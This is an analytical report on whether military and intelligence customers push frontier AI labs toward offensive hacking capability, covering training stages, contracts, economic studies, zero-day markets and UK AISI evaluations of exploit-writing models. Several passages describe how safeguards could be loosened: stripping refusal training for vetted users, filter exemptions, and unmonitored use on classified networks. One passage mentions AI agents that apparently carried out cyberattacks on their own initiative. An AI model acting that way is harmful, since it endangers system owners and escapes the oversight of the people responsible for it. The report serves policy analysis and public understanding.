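# How defence customers may shape frontier AI labs' development of offensive cyber capability

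## How language models gain hacking skill, and how armed forces buy them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They sell those models to businesses and the public, and now also to armed forces and signals-intelligence agencies, which gather intelligence by intercepting communications and breaking into networks. These defence customers use language models for much of their paperwork and, according to press reports, for some hacking. A model that writes and debugs software well can also help someone break into software, which raises the question of whether defence customers change what the labs train their models to do, and if so, how.

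### One flaw, two uses

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into, spy on, disrupt or damage computer systems without their owner's consent. Defensive work protects systems on the owner's behalf by finding and fixing weak points and watching for intruders.

The US military distinguishes offence from defence slightly differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing paper for members of Congress, says that offensive operations "project power by the application of force in and through cyberspace", while defensive operations protect the military's own networks and other friendly ones. But defensive operations can take place outside those networks. Under a policy known as "defend forward", US forces try to stop malicious activity at its source, so an operation that the Pentagon classes as defensive may involve entering someone else's computer.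 Spying also fits poorly under "application of force". A simpler test is whether the computer's owner consented, which makes both spying and such defensive intrusions offensive.

Offensive and defensive cyber work are hard to separate because both can start with finding the same software flaw. Suppose a mail program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for the sender's name and never checks whether the name fits. A very long name spills into adjacent memory and crashes the program. To discover this, somebody has to read the code, suspect that a check is missing, try an oversized name and watch what happens. Up to this point, the work is the same for attack and defence. The finder can then send a short fix to the program's maintainers, or build an exploit by adjusting the name until the spillover makes the program run commands of the sender's choosing.

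Anthropic makes the same point about Mythos Preview, a model it released in 2026 to a restricted set of users: the improvements that made the model much better at patching flaws also made it much better at exploiting them. The pairing is older than language models. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which automated systems found flaws, patched their own software and attacked the same kinds of flaw in their rivals' software, all without human help. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, describe these systems as impressive but narrow, since they could handle only the program formats and types of flaw that the contest had fixed in advance. (The four researchers work at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, so they write from inside one of the customers.)

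The overlap is large but not total, because building an exploit takes further steps that a person writing a patch can often skip. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) attribute Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos Preview back from general release mainly to the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join them into a complete one. Earlier models were uneven at finding and exploiting flaws. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when given the published descriptions, but did poorly on flaws that had not been described to them. A model can therefore be better at one skill than the other, which leaves some room for a lab, or a lab's customer, to favour one.

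Publishing a flaw so that people can fix it also tells attackers where to look. *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic research finding that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours rather than weeks, so each disclosure starts a race between those who patch and those who attack. Keeping a flaw secret is also risky, because tools that exploit it can be stolen. About a decade ago, an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put stolen National Security Agency (NSA) hacking tools up for sale online. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which used an exploit called EternalBlue, hit 200,000 organisations in 150 countries. *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Matishak, 2026) describes it as the best-known of the attacks that US officials trace to the theft.

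### Where a buyer could have a say

A lab makes a model in stages. A customer could in principle influence any stage, though some would be much easier to influence than others.

The first is pretraining. The lab trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and computer code. The model learns programming and a good deal about security this way, because the internet is full of source code, bug reports and write-ups of old attacks. A customer could pay for computing power, supply its own text, or ask the lab not to filter out material about hacking. Supplying text is awkward for an intelligence agency, because the text would leave traces in a model that the lab sells to everybody else. The lab could avoid this by pretraining a separate frontier model for the agency, but that would be extremely expensive.

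Next, the lab uses reinforcement learning: it sets the model a task, lets it make many attempts, scores each one with a program, and adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. According to Dotterrer and colleagues, pretraining supplies broad knowledge and reinforcement learning supplies strategy, through trial and error. Automatic scoring makes the method practical on a large scale, and breaking software suits it unusually well because a program can check whether the target crashed or the model extracted a planted secret.

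Anthropic's own testing shows what such a score can look like. The company ran its models against roughly 7,000 entry points in a collection of software and graded the results on a five-tier scale. The best result from its earlier model, Opus 4.6, was a single crash at the third tier. Mythos Preview reached the top tier, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. This was an evaluation, and Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for these abilities, which it attributes to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. But a score of this kind could serve equally well as a training reward, and outsiders would have trouble telling from the finished model whether a lab had used one.

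Reinforcement learning is the natural stage of training for a customer to influence if it wants a model with more raw skill. An agency could build practice networks that resemble an adversary's equipment and give them to the lab, or lend experienced operators to design tasks and check the scoring. A lab that expects to sell to military hackers could also build such tasks without being asked. Economists would still call this demand pull, their term for innovation that follows what buyers want or what sellers expect them to want.

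After that, the lab trains the model how to respond to people, including when to decline requests. It shows the model requests for help with an attack, paired with refusals, and rewards answers that follow the lab's rules. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves most of the underlying skill intact. Undoing this training, or never fully applying it, costs little compared with the earlier stages. A customer could therefore ask for a permissive version, with fewer refusals for vetted users, without asking for any new ability. It could also ask the lab to train a private copy further on the agency's own material, which avoids putting secrets into a shared model.

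Labs also add filters once the model is in service. A classifier, usually a smaller model, scans what users type and what the main model produces, and blocks exchanges that look like preparation for an attack. The lab's staff may also review suspicious accounts. A defence customer could ask for an exemption from the blocking. It could also insist on running the model inside a classified network, where the lab may see little or nothing of what the model does. A model's safeguards consist of these filters, refusals, monitoring and checks on who the user is.

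Finally, the lab decides who gets the model. Anthropic released Mythos Preview through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, and the NSA is among the model's reported users. A customer can seek earlier or fuller access than others have. A government can also press the lab to withhold a model, for example from foreign firms or the public.

After delivery, hackers can also adapt how they use a model without changing the model itself, by connecting it to their own tools and giving it instructions that suit their targets. A forward-deployed engineer, an employee of the lab who works inside the customer's organisation, may help them. Dotterrer and colleagues note that early agents needed specialised software around them to carry out an attack in several stages, and that frontier models increasingly manage attacks across several machines without it. If so, a military unit can use a standard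 product for offensive operations and has less reason to ask the lab for anything special.

### The American buyers

The Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, buys much of its general-purpose AI through one central office. A December 2021 memo ordered the creation of this office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), to set policy on data and AI and spread tools that work across the department. It first reported to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the department moved it down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". In November 2026 the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence"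 instead of "artificial intelligence". Its programmes and partnerships continue. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office now tells the public less about itself and that its leadership page had shrunk to two names.

The CDAO buys for staff across the department, from clerks to combat staff. It runs GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 and, by the CDAO's description, serves all of the department's military, civilian and contract employees. A contract between the CDAO and a frontier lab is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of demand for hacking capability.

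Cyber Command is the military's hacking and network-defence force. According to the Congressional Research Service, its Cyber Mission Force has 133 teams and had over 6,200 people when it reached full strength in 2018. Some teams defend military networks, some conduct operations in support of commanders in the field, and some track foreign hackers and try to defeat them. The command created the post of chief AI officer in 2025. According to budget documents quoted in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026), the AI is for sifting large volumes of data, spotting malicious activity and responding faster than people can. This description is mostly defensive, but it does not rule out offensive uses, because a command that does both kinds of work has good reason to emphasise defence in public.

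Army Cyber Command is the Army's part of this structure, and the Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps have equivalents. Each service supports Cyber Command's teams, so an award to Army Cyber Command can affect the same operations as an award to Cyber Command itself.

The NSA's two main missions are signals intelligence and protecting the government's most sensitive systems. Its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, builds custom tools for getting into foreign networks, usually for espionage. The unit also helped make Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. In July 2026 the agency restored the unit's name, ten years after a reorganisation split its developers from its operators. A broader overhaul followed in September. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that AI and cybersecurity will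 each get their own centre, while the hacking unit is expected to sit under a third, for global intelligence.

General Joshua Rudd directs the NSA and commands Cyber Command, a dual role that dates from 2010. MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie* says that officials meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that Congress later barred any separation until Cyber Command had the systems to operate alone. The two organisations share a campus and resources at Fort Meade, Maryland. A report that "the NSA" has a model therefore does not establish whether spies, military operators or network defenders are using it, and a model that one organisation obtains may well reach the other.

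US law allows these bodies to conduct offensive cyber operations, within limits. In a defence act for 2012, Congress affirmed that the department may conduct such operations when the president directs it to. In another for 2019, it affirmed that the department may act clandestinely in cyberspace short of open hostilities. The current presidential guidance is classified. A contract that forbade only unlawful use would therefore allow a great deal of hacking.

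### What a contract figure means

Public discussion of these purchases relies heavily on dollar figures, and the largest figure is usually the least informative. In an invented example, the Pentagon signs a two-year agreement with a lab for a prototype planning assistant, worth "up to $100 million". That figure is the contract ceiling, the most the government can spend under the agreement. At signing, the department commits $3 million to a first round of work. This is an obligation, money the government has legally bound itself to pay. Six months later, officials are pleased with the work and obligate another $12 million. A new official with other priorities then takes over and orders nothing more. The lab receives at most $15 million, so counting the ceiling as revenue would overstate the deal nearly sevenfold.

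Suppose also that the agreement is an other transaction agreement (OTA), a type of defence contract that falls outside the ordinary acquisition rules. Congress allows OTAs mainly for research and prototypes, partly to attract companies that have no experience of government accounting. Less is also disclosed publicly about them. For the invented contract, the public record might be one paragraph giving the lab's name, the ceiling, the first obligation, an end date and a phrase about prototype AI for national security. Nobody could tell from that paragraph whether the assistant schedules lorries or helps a hacking team choose its targets. The public information about OpenAI's June 2025 award from the CDAO was similar, with a ceiling of $200 million, just under $2 million obligated at signing and few details of the product, as Breaking Defense reported in *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with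 $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*.

It is unclear whether a contract's obligations or its ceiling matters more for a customer's influence. Obligations measure what the buyer has committed. But a lab choosing what to train next year could give more weight to a high ceiling, or to the further work that might follow, than to the money it has already received.

### Which change, if any

The claim that defence customers shape offensive cyber capability can mean four things. Customers may change a model's raw skill, so that training produces a model able to break into systems it otherwise could not. They may change the safeguards, so that the lab removes refusals or filters for one user while the model's skill stays the same. They may change who gets access and when, so that the NSA, for example, gets a model months before a hospital's security team gets the same model with the same safeguards. Or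 they may change nothing, and simply buy what the lab would have built anyway and use it against their own targets.

These are separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A permissive version shows that a lab relaxed its safeguards for somebody, but not which tasks it used in reinforcement learning. A Cyber Command contract with a high ceiling is compatible with all four claims. The claim about raw skill is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing the model with the one the lab would have trained without the customer, and labs publish little about their training tasks. It may also matter most, because skill trained into a lab's main model reaches every later user of that model and anyone who steals it, whereas removing a safeguard for one agency affects only that agency's copy, at least at first.

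## The view that defence demand pulls training towards offence

Several scholars and campaigners argue that armed forces are changing what AI companies build. They mostly write about targeting, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and mention hacking only in passing. Readers therefore have to piece together the case about hacking skill from arguments about other uses.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, comes close to stating this view. In 2026 the news site The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and obtained more than 400 pages. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Goodfriend takes these pages as evidence that engineers are "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. If she is right, the Pentagon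 is helping to develop the technology, which gives it more say in the product than it would have if it bought a finished one.

Others focus on defence spending and investment. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) found that Pentagon contracts with companies specialising in AI had grown exponentially, particularly since 2020. AI is still a modest share of a $1 trillion budget, but Toh and Ayoub expect spending to grow because the Pentagon is pushing the military to become an "AI-first" force. In a Chatham House paper on how rising defence investment could affect the AI race, Bego (2026) describes a rise of "patriotic tech", in which commercial companies that once avoided defence work, including frontier labs, pursue defence contracts. Project Ploughshares' *Venture Capital and the Militarization of Innovation* calls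 the combination of rising budgets, venture capital and start-ups "momentum that feeds on itself".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, comes closest to making this argument about hacking. Asked in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* about AI agents that had carried out cyberattacks apparently on their own initiative, she answered, "They were trained that way." She meant that companies cannot shift the blame onto their models, and she did not claim that a military customer had wanted the skill. Her words would also fit a skill that arose as a by-product of general training, and Anthropic denies having explicitly trained Mythos Preview to write exploits.

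Khlaaf also thinks much of the pressure comes from the sellers. She told the AI Now Institute that the military push for AI is "led primarily by AI labs and technologists". Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the labs used talk of an arms race with China to win acceptance for lower safety standards. Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, similarly argues that venture capitalists, whose investment in US defence start-ups doubled between 2019 and 2022, influence both what armies buy and how they operate. On these accounts, a lab might decide on its own to train a model to hack, and then persuade Cyber Command that it needs one. The model would be the same as if Cyber Command had asked for it.

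### Business that may never come

A lab chooses its training tasks months before it knows who will buy the model, so it has to work from expectations. An invented example shows how much can depend on them. Suppose that training a model specifically for hacking costs $20 million, and that a lab doing so has a 30% chance of winning a $50 million contract on which it keeps half the price as profit. The expected return is

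0.30 × $50 million × 0.50 = $7.5 million,

which falls $12.5 million short of the cost. Now suppose the lab's executives also see a 10% chance that the training will lead to $500 million of later business at the same margin. That adds

0.10 × $500 million × 0.50 = $25 million,

and the total of $32.5 million exceeds the cost by $12.5 million. The training now pays, although more than three-quarters of the expected return comes from contracts that nobody has offered. The break-even point is a 5% chance of the later business. An executive who puts the chance at 4% turns the project down and one who puts it at 6% approves it, and neither has much to base the number on.

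The calculation favours the demand-pull view because it attributes the lab's entire chance of winning the first contract and the later business to the special training. A lab with a strong general model might win the same work without it. If the ordinary model already had a 25% chance of the first contract and an 8% chance of the later business, the special training would add only five and two percentage points. Those gains are worth $1.25 million and $5 million, well under the cost.

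Banks and security companies also pay for models that find flaws, and their demand could make the training worthwhile again. If the same training brought in $15 million of profit from them, the defence customer would need to cover only the remaining $5 million, and the $6.25 million would be enough. Defence demand would then have decided whether the training went ahead, while paying for a fairly small part of it.

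Labs have some reason to expect large sums from defence customers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine AI firms in the last fiscal year, with contract ceilings far above that. The count includes companies that only own a large stake in a recipient. But companies can also lose defence business. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. Toh and Ayoub report that the work produced no effective prototype, and the Army later moved the contract to Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons.

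### Tests, engineers, secrets and rivals

Whatever test a buyer uses to compare models is likely to become a training target. Suppose an agency scores models on how far they get into a replica network in eight hours. A lab that wants the contract will build similar practice tasks, as labs do for any benchmark that customers care about. The Intercept reports that, under the 2025 contracts, the four labs may receive the department's benchmark datasets and briefings on its missions and threats, partly to inform how they develop their technology. These terms cover every military use of AI, so they don't show whether anyone has given a lab a hacking benchmark.

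A lab could meet some defence requirements without changing its model's skill. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told SpaceX employees in January 2026 that he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", as SecurityWeek reported. A lab can meet this demand by removing refusals. The Pentagon also makes defensive demands. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June that AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation, according to Military Times (2026).

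Defence demand can also influence training less formally, through lab engineers who work inside an agency. An engineer might notice that a model loses track of its task every time it reaches the fifth machine in a practice network. She would report this to her company like any other bug, and a colleague would add similar tasks to the next round of training. The next model would then be better at moving through networks, even though nobody had ordered an offensive capability. The labs' contracts provide for "iterative refinement" of frontier models in several areas, including cybersecurity, and a February 2026 amendment allows OpenAI to place engineers with combatant commands, which include Cyber Command.

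The most useful feedback would come from operations against real targets. Current and former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that tests were under way to see whether Mythos could get into highly protected foreign networks. A record of where Mythos failed would be useful to Anthropic, but an intelligence agency has strong reasons not to share one, since it would reveal the target and the method.

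Secrecy also limits what agencies can do with data only they hold, such as the layout of foreign networks, logs of past operations and flaws nobody else knows about. The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models raises new security risks* (March 2026) described a plan to train military-specific models on classified intelligence. The outlet was small and has since closed, so its account needs confirmation. If it is accurate, the resulting skill would stay in a separate military model and not reach the lab's other customers. An agency could still affect the model those customers use by writing unclassified exercises that pose the same kind of problem without the secret details.

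Rivalry among suppliers could strengthen each of these influences. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that three other labs were negotiating their own terms while the Pentagon was threatening to cut Anthropic off in February 2026. An analyst quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer thought the other labs' willingness to comply left Anthropic with little bargaining power. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks and left Anthropic out, according to DW. Michael said relying on a single company would have been irresponsible, The Commercial Dispatch reported. A commentary in Just Security called the threat of exclusion an attempt to "fracture the industry" and urged the labs to refuse together.

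That dispute was over terms of use. Rivalry could change what labs train only if the customer chose between models on how well they hack. One episode suggests it might. The NSA was allowed to keep using Anthropic's products despite the original ban, and its senior officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder for them to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. A competing lab could conclude that being best at this work protects a supplier even when it has fallen out with the Pentagon. It is not known whether any lab has concluded this, and the officials' stated reason for wanting to keep Mythos was defensive.

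### Police contracts and facial recognition in China

The best causal evidence that a security agency's contracts change what AI companies produce comes from facial recognition in China. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied how working for the police affects a firm's commercial products. Commercial output might fall because engineers assigned to the police contract cannot work on products for shops. But it might rise if the firm gains access to surveillance video, because an algorithm trained on that video can be used in products for both police and shops.

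The economists compared winners of police contracts only with other winners, because stronger firms win more contracts and a comparison with firms that had none would mislead. They identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms, matched them to 28,023 contracts with public security agencies, and used official registration records to count the software each firm released. They called a contract "data-rich" if the agency's district had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median district at the time, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They measured how each firm's output changed after its first contract, and how much larger the change was for firms with data-rich contracts.

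Three years after its first police contract, a firm with a data-scarce contract had released about 5.8 more commercial products than just before the contract, after adjusting for industry-wide trends. A firm with a data-rich contract had released about 1.9 more than that, equal to 20.2% of its output before the contract. The extra gain in government products was larger, at 2.9 products or 51.9%. The additional data therefore raised both kinds of output and shifted the mix towards government products. In an earlier version of the paper (2021), the same economists warned that a surveillance state's demand may promote growth and still "distort innovation".

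Firms with data-rich contracts were already older and better funded, which could have explained the result. But before the contracts, the two groups showed no significant difference in how their output was changing. The extra output also persisted when the economists allowed for contract size, local wealth and the tasks each contract specified, and when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most. The study has two weaknesses. A neural network sorted products by intended customer with a median accuracy of only 72%, and the economists inferred how much data a firm received from the number of cameras nearby.

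David Yang, one of the three, explains the commercial gain as "algorithm spillover" in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022). He says a firm can use one algorithm in several places at once, so it doesn't have to choose between government and commercial work. Something similar could happen at a frontier lab. Engineers can write practice tasks for a military customer and use them to train the general model, and every customer then gets whatever skill the model learns from those tasks.

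However, the study leaves a large gap in the evidence for the demand-pull view. Every firm in the main comparison had a police contract, so the 1.9 extra products measure the value of more data. They do not measure the value of the state's money or the prospect of more state contracts, which made the training profitable in the hypothetical calculation. The 5.8 products that followed data-scarce contracts may partly reflect that money and prospect, but this figure is less reliable because a firm may seek its first police contract just as it begins to expand.

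In a companion paper, *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that Chinese authorities bought more facial recognition after local unrest, and they argue that such purchases also stimulate innovation in other uses of the technology. A foreign crisis might similarly lead signals-intelligence agencies to buy more hacking tools.

### Public research money and private research

*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines whether government research spending leads companies to spend more of their own money on research or lets them spend less. It uses data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France.

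Governments may fund industries that are already thriving or prop up ones that are failing, and either would distort a simple comparison. Defence budgets help avoid this problem because they change in response to wars and threats, which have little to do with any one industry's prospects. In the version published in 2025, the economists therefore used predicted changes in defence research spending to isolate the part of government funding that did not depend on how an industry was doing. Defence research spending rose sharply in many countries after 2001.

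On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry or firm raised private research spending there by 5% to 6%. ITIF (2019), a US technology-policy institute, cites the paper's 2019 version for a figure of 4.3% for defence research alone. Government-funded research also raised private research in the same industry in other countries.

If labs respond as these companies did, Pentagon research money would add to their own effort on whatever it paid for. But the study covers research funding, whereas many defence customers pay to use a finished model. It also measures how much research companies did, not what it was for. A lab could spend more on research because of a Pentagon grant but put the extra into work unrelated to defence, such as accounting software.

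### How governments bought secret flaws

People who sell undisclosed software flaws are selling hacking capability itself. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, or has had no time to fix, is called a zero-day. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, many of the first people to look for such flaws cared more about recognition from other hackers, or safer software, than about payment. The first two bounty programmes for flaws, both private, opened in 2002 and 2005, according to eWeek's *Private Software Flaw Sales Leave Dangerous Gaps in Security*, and the market then grew enormously within a few years.

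Governments became important buyers of software flaws. The NSA set aside $25.1 million for covert purchases of them in fiscal 2013. *Multiple overlapping zero day markets* (2015), a blog post summarising a paper by Mailyn Fidler, estimates that this could buy a minimum of between 100 and 625 flaws a year, which implies prices of roughly $40,000 to $250,000 each. Agencies also used exploits they had not bought. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* reports that the CIA had bought four of the fourteen exploits it held for Apple's iPhone software at the time of a large leak.

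Private companies formed to meet this demand, hiring programmers to find flaws and write exploits, with prices starting at about $50,000, according to a Reuters report quoted in Cyber Defense Magazine. Prices rose with the number of computers running the software and with how long the flaw was likely to stay exclusive. Some companies sold subscriptions that guaranteed a certain number of exploits a year. In Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs*, Stephen Sims, who teaches exploit writing and sells his own exploits, says small intelligence firms around Washington buy flaws and resell them, typically to government bodies. He says these firms pay more than other buyers and require silence. Such sales gave people who might once have reported a flaw to the software's maker a financial reason to keep it quiet.

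This looks very much like demand pull, since state money affected who searched for flaws, what they searched for and whom they told. But it is weaker evidence than either economic study, because nobody compared similar researchers with and without government buyers, and software companies and criminals were offering money too. The Internet Governance Project describes the buyers as "reputed to be" state agencies and says outsiders know too little about the demand side.

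The demand has also been unsteady. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, found that zero-day exploitation had become harder and more expensive, and that sellers faced "feast-or-famine" contract cycles. Middlemen with earlier government ties drove up costs further. A small firm that depends on such sales has to follow the buyer's wishes or close, but a lab with other income can ignore an unreliable customer.

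### How far frontier labs resemble these firms

The Chinese firms depended on government data. In 2019 the founder of a leading firm called it the biggest source of data for companies like his, and Beraja and colleagues note that private data was no close substitute. Frontier labs depend much less on the state, because they can build and score hacking exercises themselves from public code. An agency would still know more about unusual targets, such as a foreign military's communications equipment. That knowledge might matter for the hardest operations but make little difference to the general skill of finding flaws in common software.

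Secrecy weakens the comparison further. Beraja and colleagues point out that even if law or technology prevents a firm from reusing government data directly, its commercial products still benefit if it can reuse algorithms trained on that data. A lab working with classified material may be unable to reuse the data or the algorithms, because the trained model could itself contain secrets.

Frontier labs also differ from the specialist exploit firms in how far they depend on government revenue. Governments were among the main buyers in the exploit firms' market. Frontier labs sell to businesses and consumers as well, and the defence share of their revenue is disputed. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, lists four possible markets for AI companies: government, enterprises, consumers and the companies' own internal use. It expects the relative size and appeal of these markets to influence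 how AI develops. On that reasoning, a small defence market would have a small effect unless executives expected it to grow. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker observe, in a paper described by the AI Now Institute, that some companies offer the military models already trained on commercial data rather than models trained only for military use, so those companies developed their models for the commercial market first.

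Buyers of software flaws pay extra for exclusivity, because a flaw loses its value once the software's maker learns of it and issues a fix. A lab that trains hacking skill into its main model also sells that skill to the people who defend an agency's targets. An agency that understood this might prefer a private model or ask for early access, and might not want the skill to spread to everyone.

Defence demand could still pull a frontier lab's training towards offence, because an extra set of training tasks can be cheap for a company of that size. The exploit sellers had to organise their whole business around the state, but a lab could spend the hypothetical $20 million on hacking tasks and carry on with its planned training for other customers.

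## The view that hacking skill comes from general coding ability

A rival to the demand-pull view is that ordinary commercial training is enough to make models good at hacking, without the extra work by labs that the demand-pull view assumes. Labs compete to sell models that write, debug and run code, and a model that learns to do this well also learns to find and exploit flaws. If so, the offensive cyber capability that defence customers buy is a by-product of commercial training, and labs would have built the same capability without ever selling to an army or an intelligence agency.

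OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), which announced a model tuned for programming, states that general improvements "translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity". Scores on one of the company's main hacking tests jumped with three successive coding models, GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI sold all three to programmers, although it also advertised the last for defensive security work.

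### Debugging and breaking in

Fixing an ordinary bug takes the same kind of reading, guessing and testing as finding a security flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its model on this work. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, ran the model through Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and asked it in about a paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model then worked alone. It found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

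Earlier commercial models needed more help. In December 2025 Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an ordinary coding model, to study a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. According to OpenAI, asking the model to find the flaw did not work, so he guided it through a security researcher's usual steps, including setting up a test copy and feeding it malformed input. Within a week, this approach had uncovered flaws that nobody had reported before.

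### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and denies having explicitly trained it for hacking. Carlini and colleagues write that its hacking abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Some press accounts, however, call the model purpose-built for hacking.

The claim needs some explaining, because the improvement was abrupt. Anthropic had its earlier model, Opus 4.6, try several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. (The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these exploits would not have worked unaided against an ordinary user.)

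A gradual general improvement could produce such a jump. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any one goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time succeeds in 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of its attempts. If better reasoning raises its reliability to 90% a step, it succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Making each step 1.5 times as reliable makes the whole exploit nearly sixty times as likely to succeed. Real models can notice a mistake and try again, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show that a sudden rise in hacking success is weak evidence of special training.

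Mythos Preview also improved at tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's system card, the technical document released with the model, reports a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a security vendor's blog post, reports that scores rose from 80.8% to 93.9% on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and from 42.3% to 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad. Training on hacking tasks probably doesn't explain the olympiad result.

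Anthropic's denial does not rule out security exercises. A lab could include some among its many coding tasks without setting out to teach exploit-writing, and Anthropic does not say whether it did. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further and claims that Anthropic did no training on security-related tasks. Anthropic also has a reason to prefer its own account, since a company attracts less blame for a skill that emerged than for one it taught. Cheng and colleagues describe the tests Anthropic uses to measure exploit-writing, so the company can tell when its training is improving that skill, whether or not it intended this.

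### Do coding and hacking improve at the same speed?

If hacking skill comes from general coding ability, the two should improve together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has the best public data on this. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate (AISI uses 80%). Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a cyber time horizon of 16 minutes, so it would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

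The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It capped how much text each model could process per task, so the results understate what the models can do but can be compared fairly over time.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task AI models can handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software engineering over roughly the same period, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit. These rates amount to growth of about 5.9-fold a year in hacking and 7.2-fold in software. Hacking skill was therefore growing no faster than coding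 skill, even though all four labs named in the Pentagon's 2025 contracts had been working for the Pentagon for part of that time. The small difference between the two rates means little, because leaving out any single model moves the cyber estimate to anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both tested in spring 2026, did far better than either of AISI's estimates had implied. Including Mythos Preview also shortened METR's software figure, but only from 4.2 months to 4.0. This could be the first sign that hacking skill is improving faster than coding skill. AISI can't tell, because its test had almost no tasks hard enough to measure these models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

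AISI also runs longer exercises. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The model begins with a foothold in the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concludes from AISI's first round of tests that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

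Two companies produced similar jumps in hacking skill within weeks of each other, which suggests a shared cause. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, against 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. AISI only raised the possibility that hacking skill is a by-product of general gains, but The Decoder reported this as AISI's finding. The two companies share more than better general training, since both also sell to security firms and have worked for the Pentagon.

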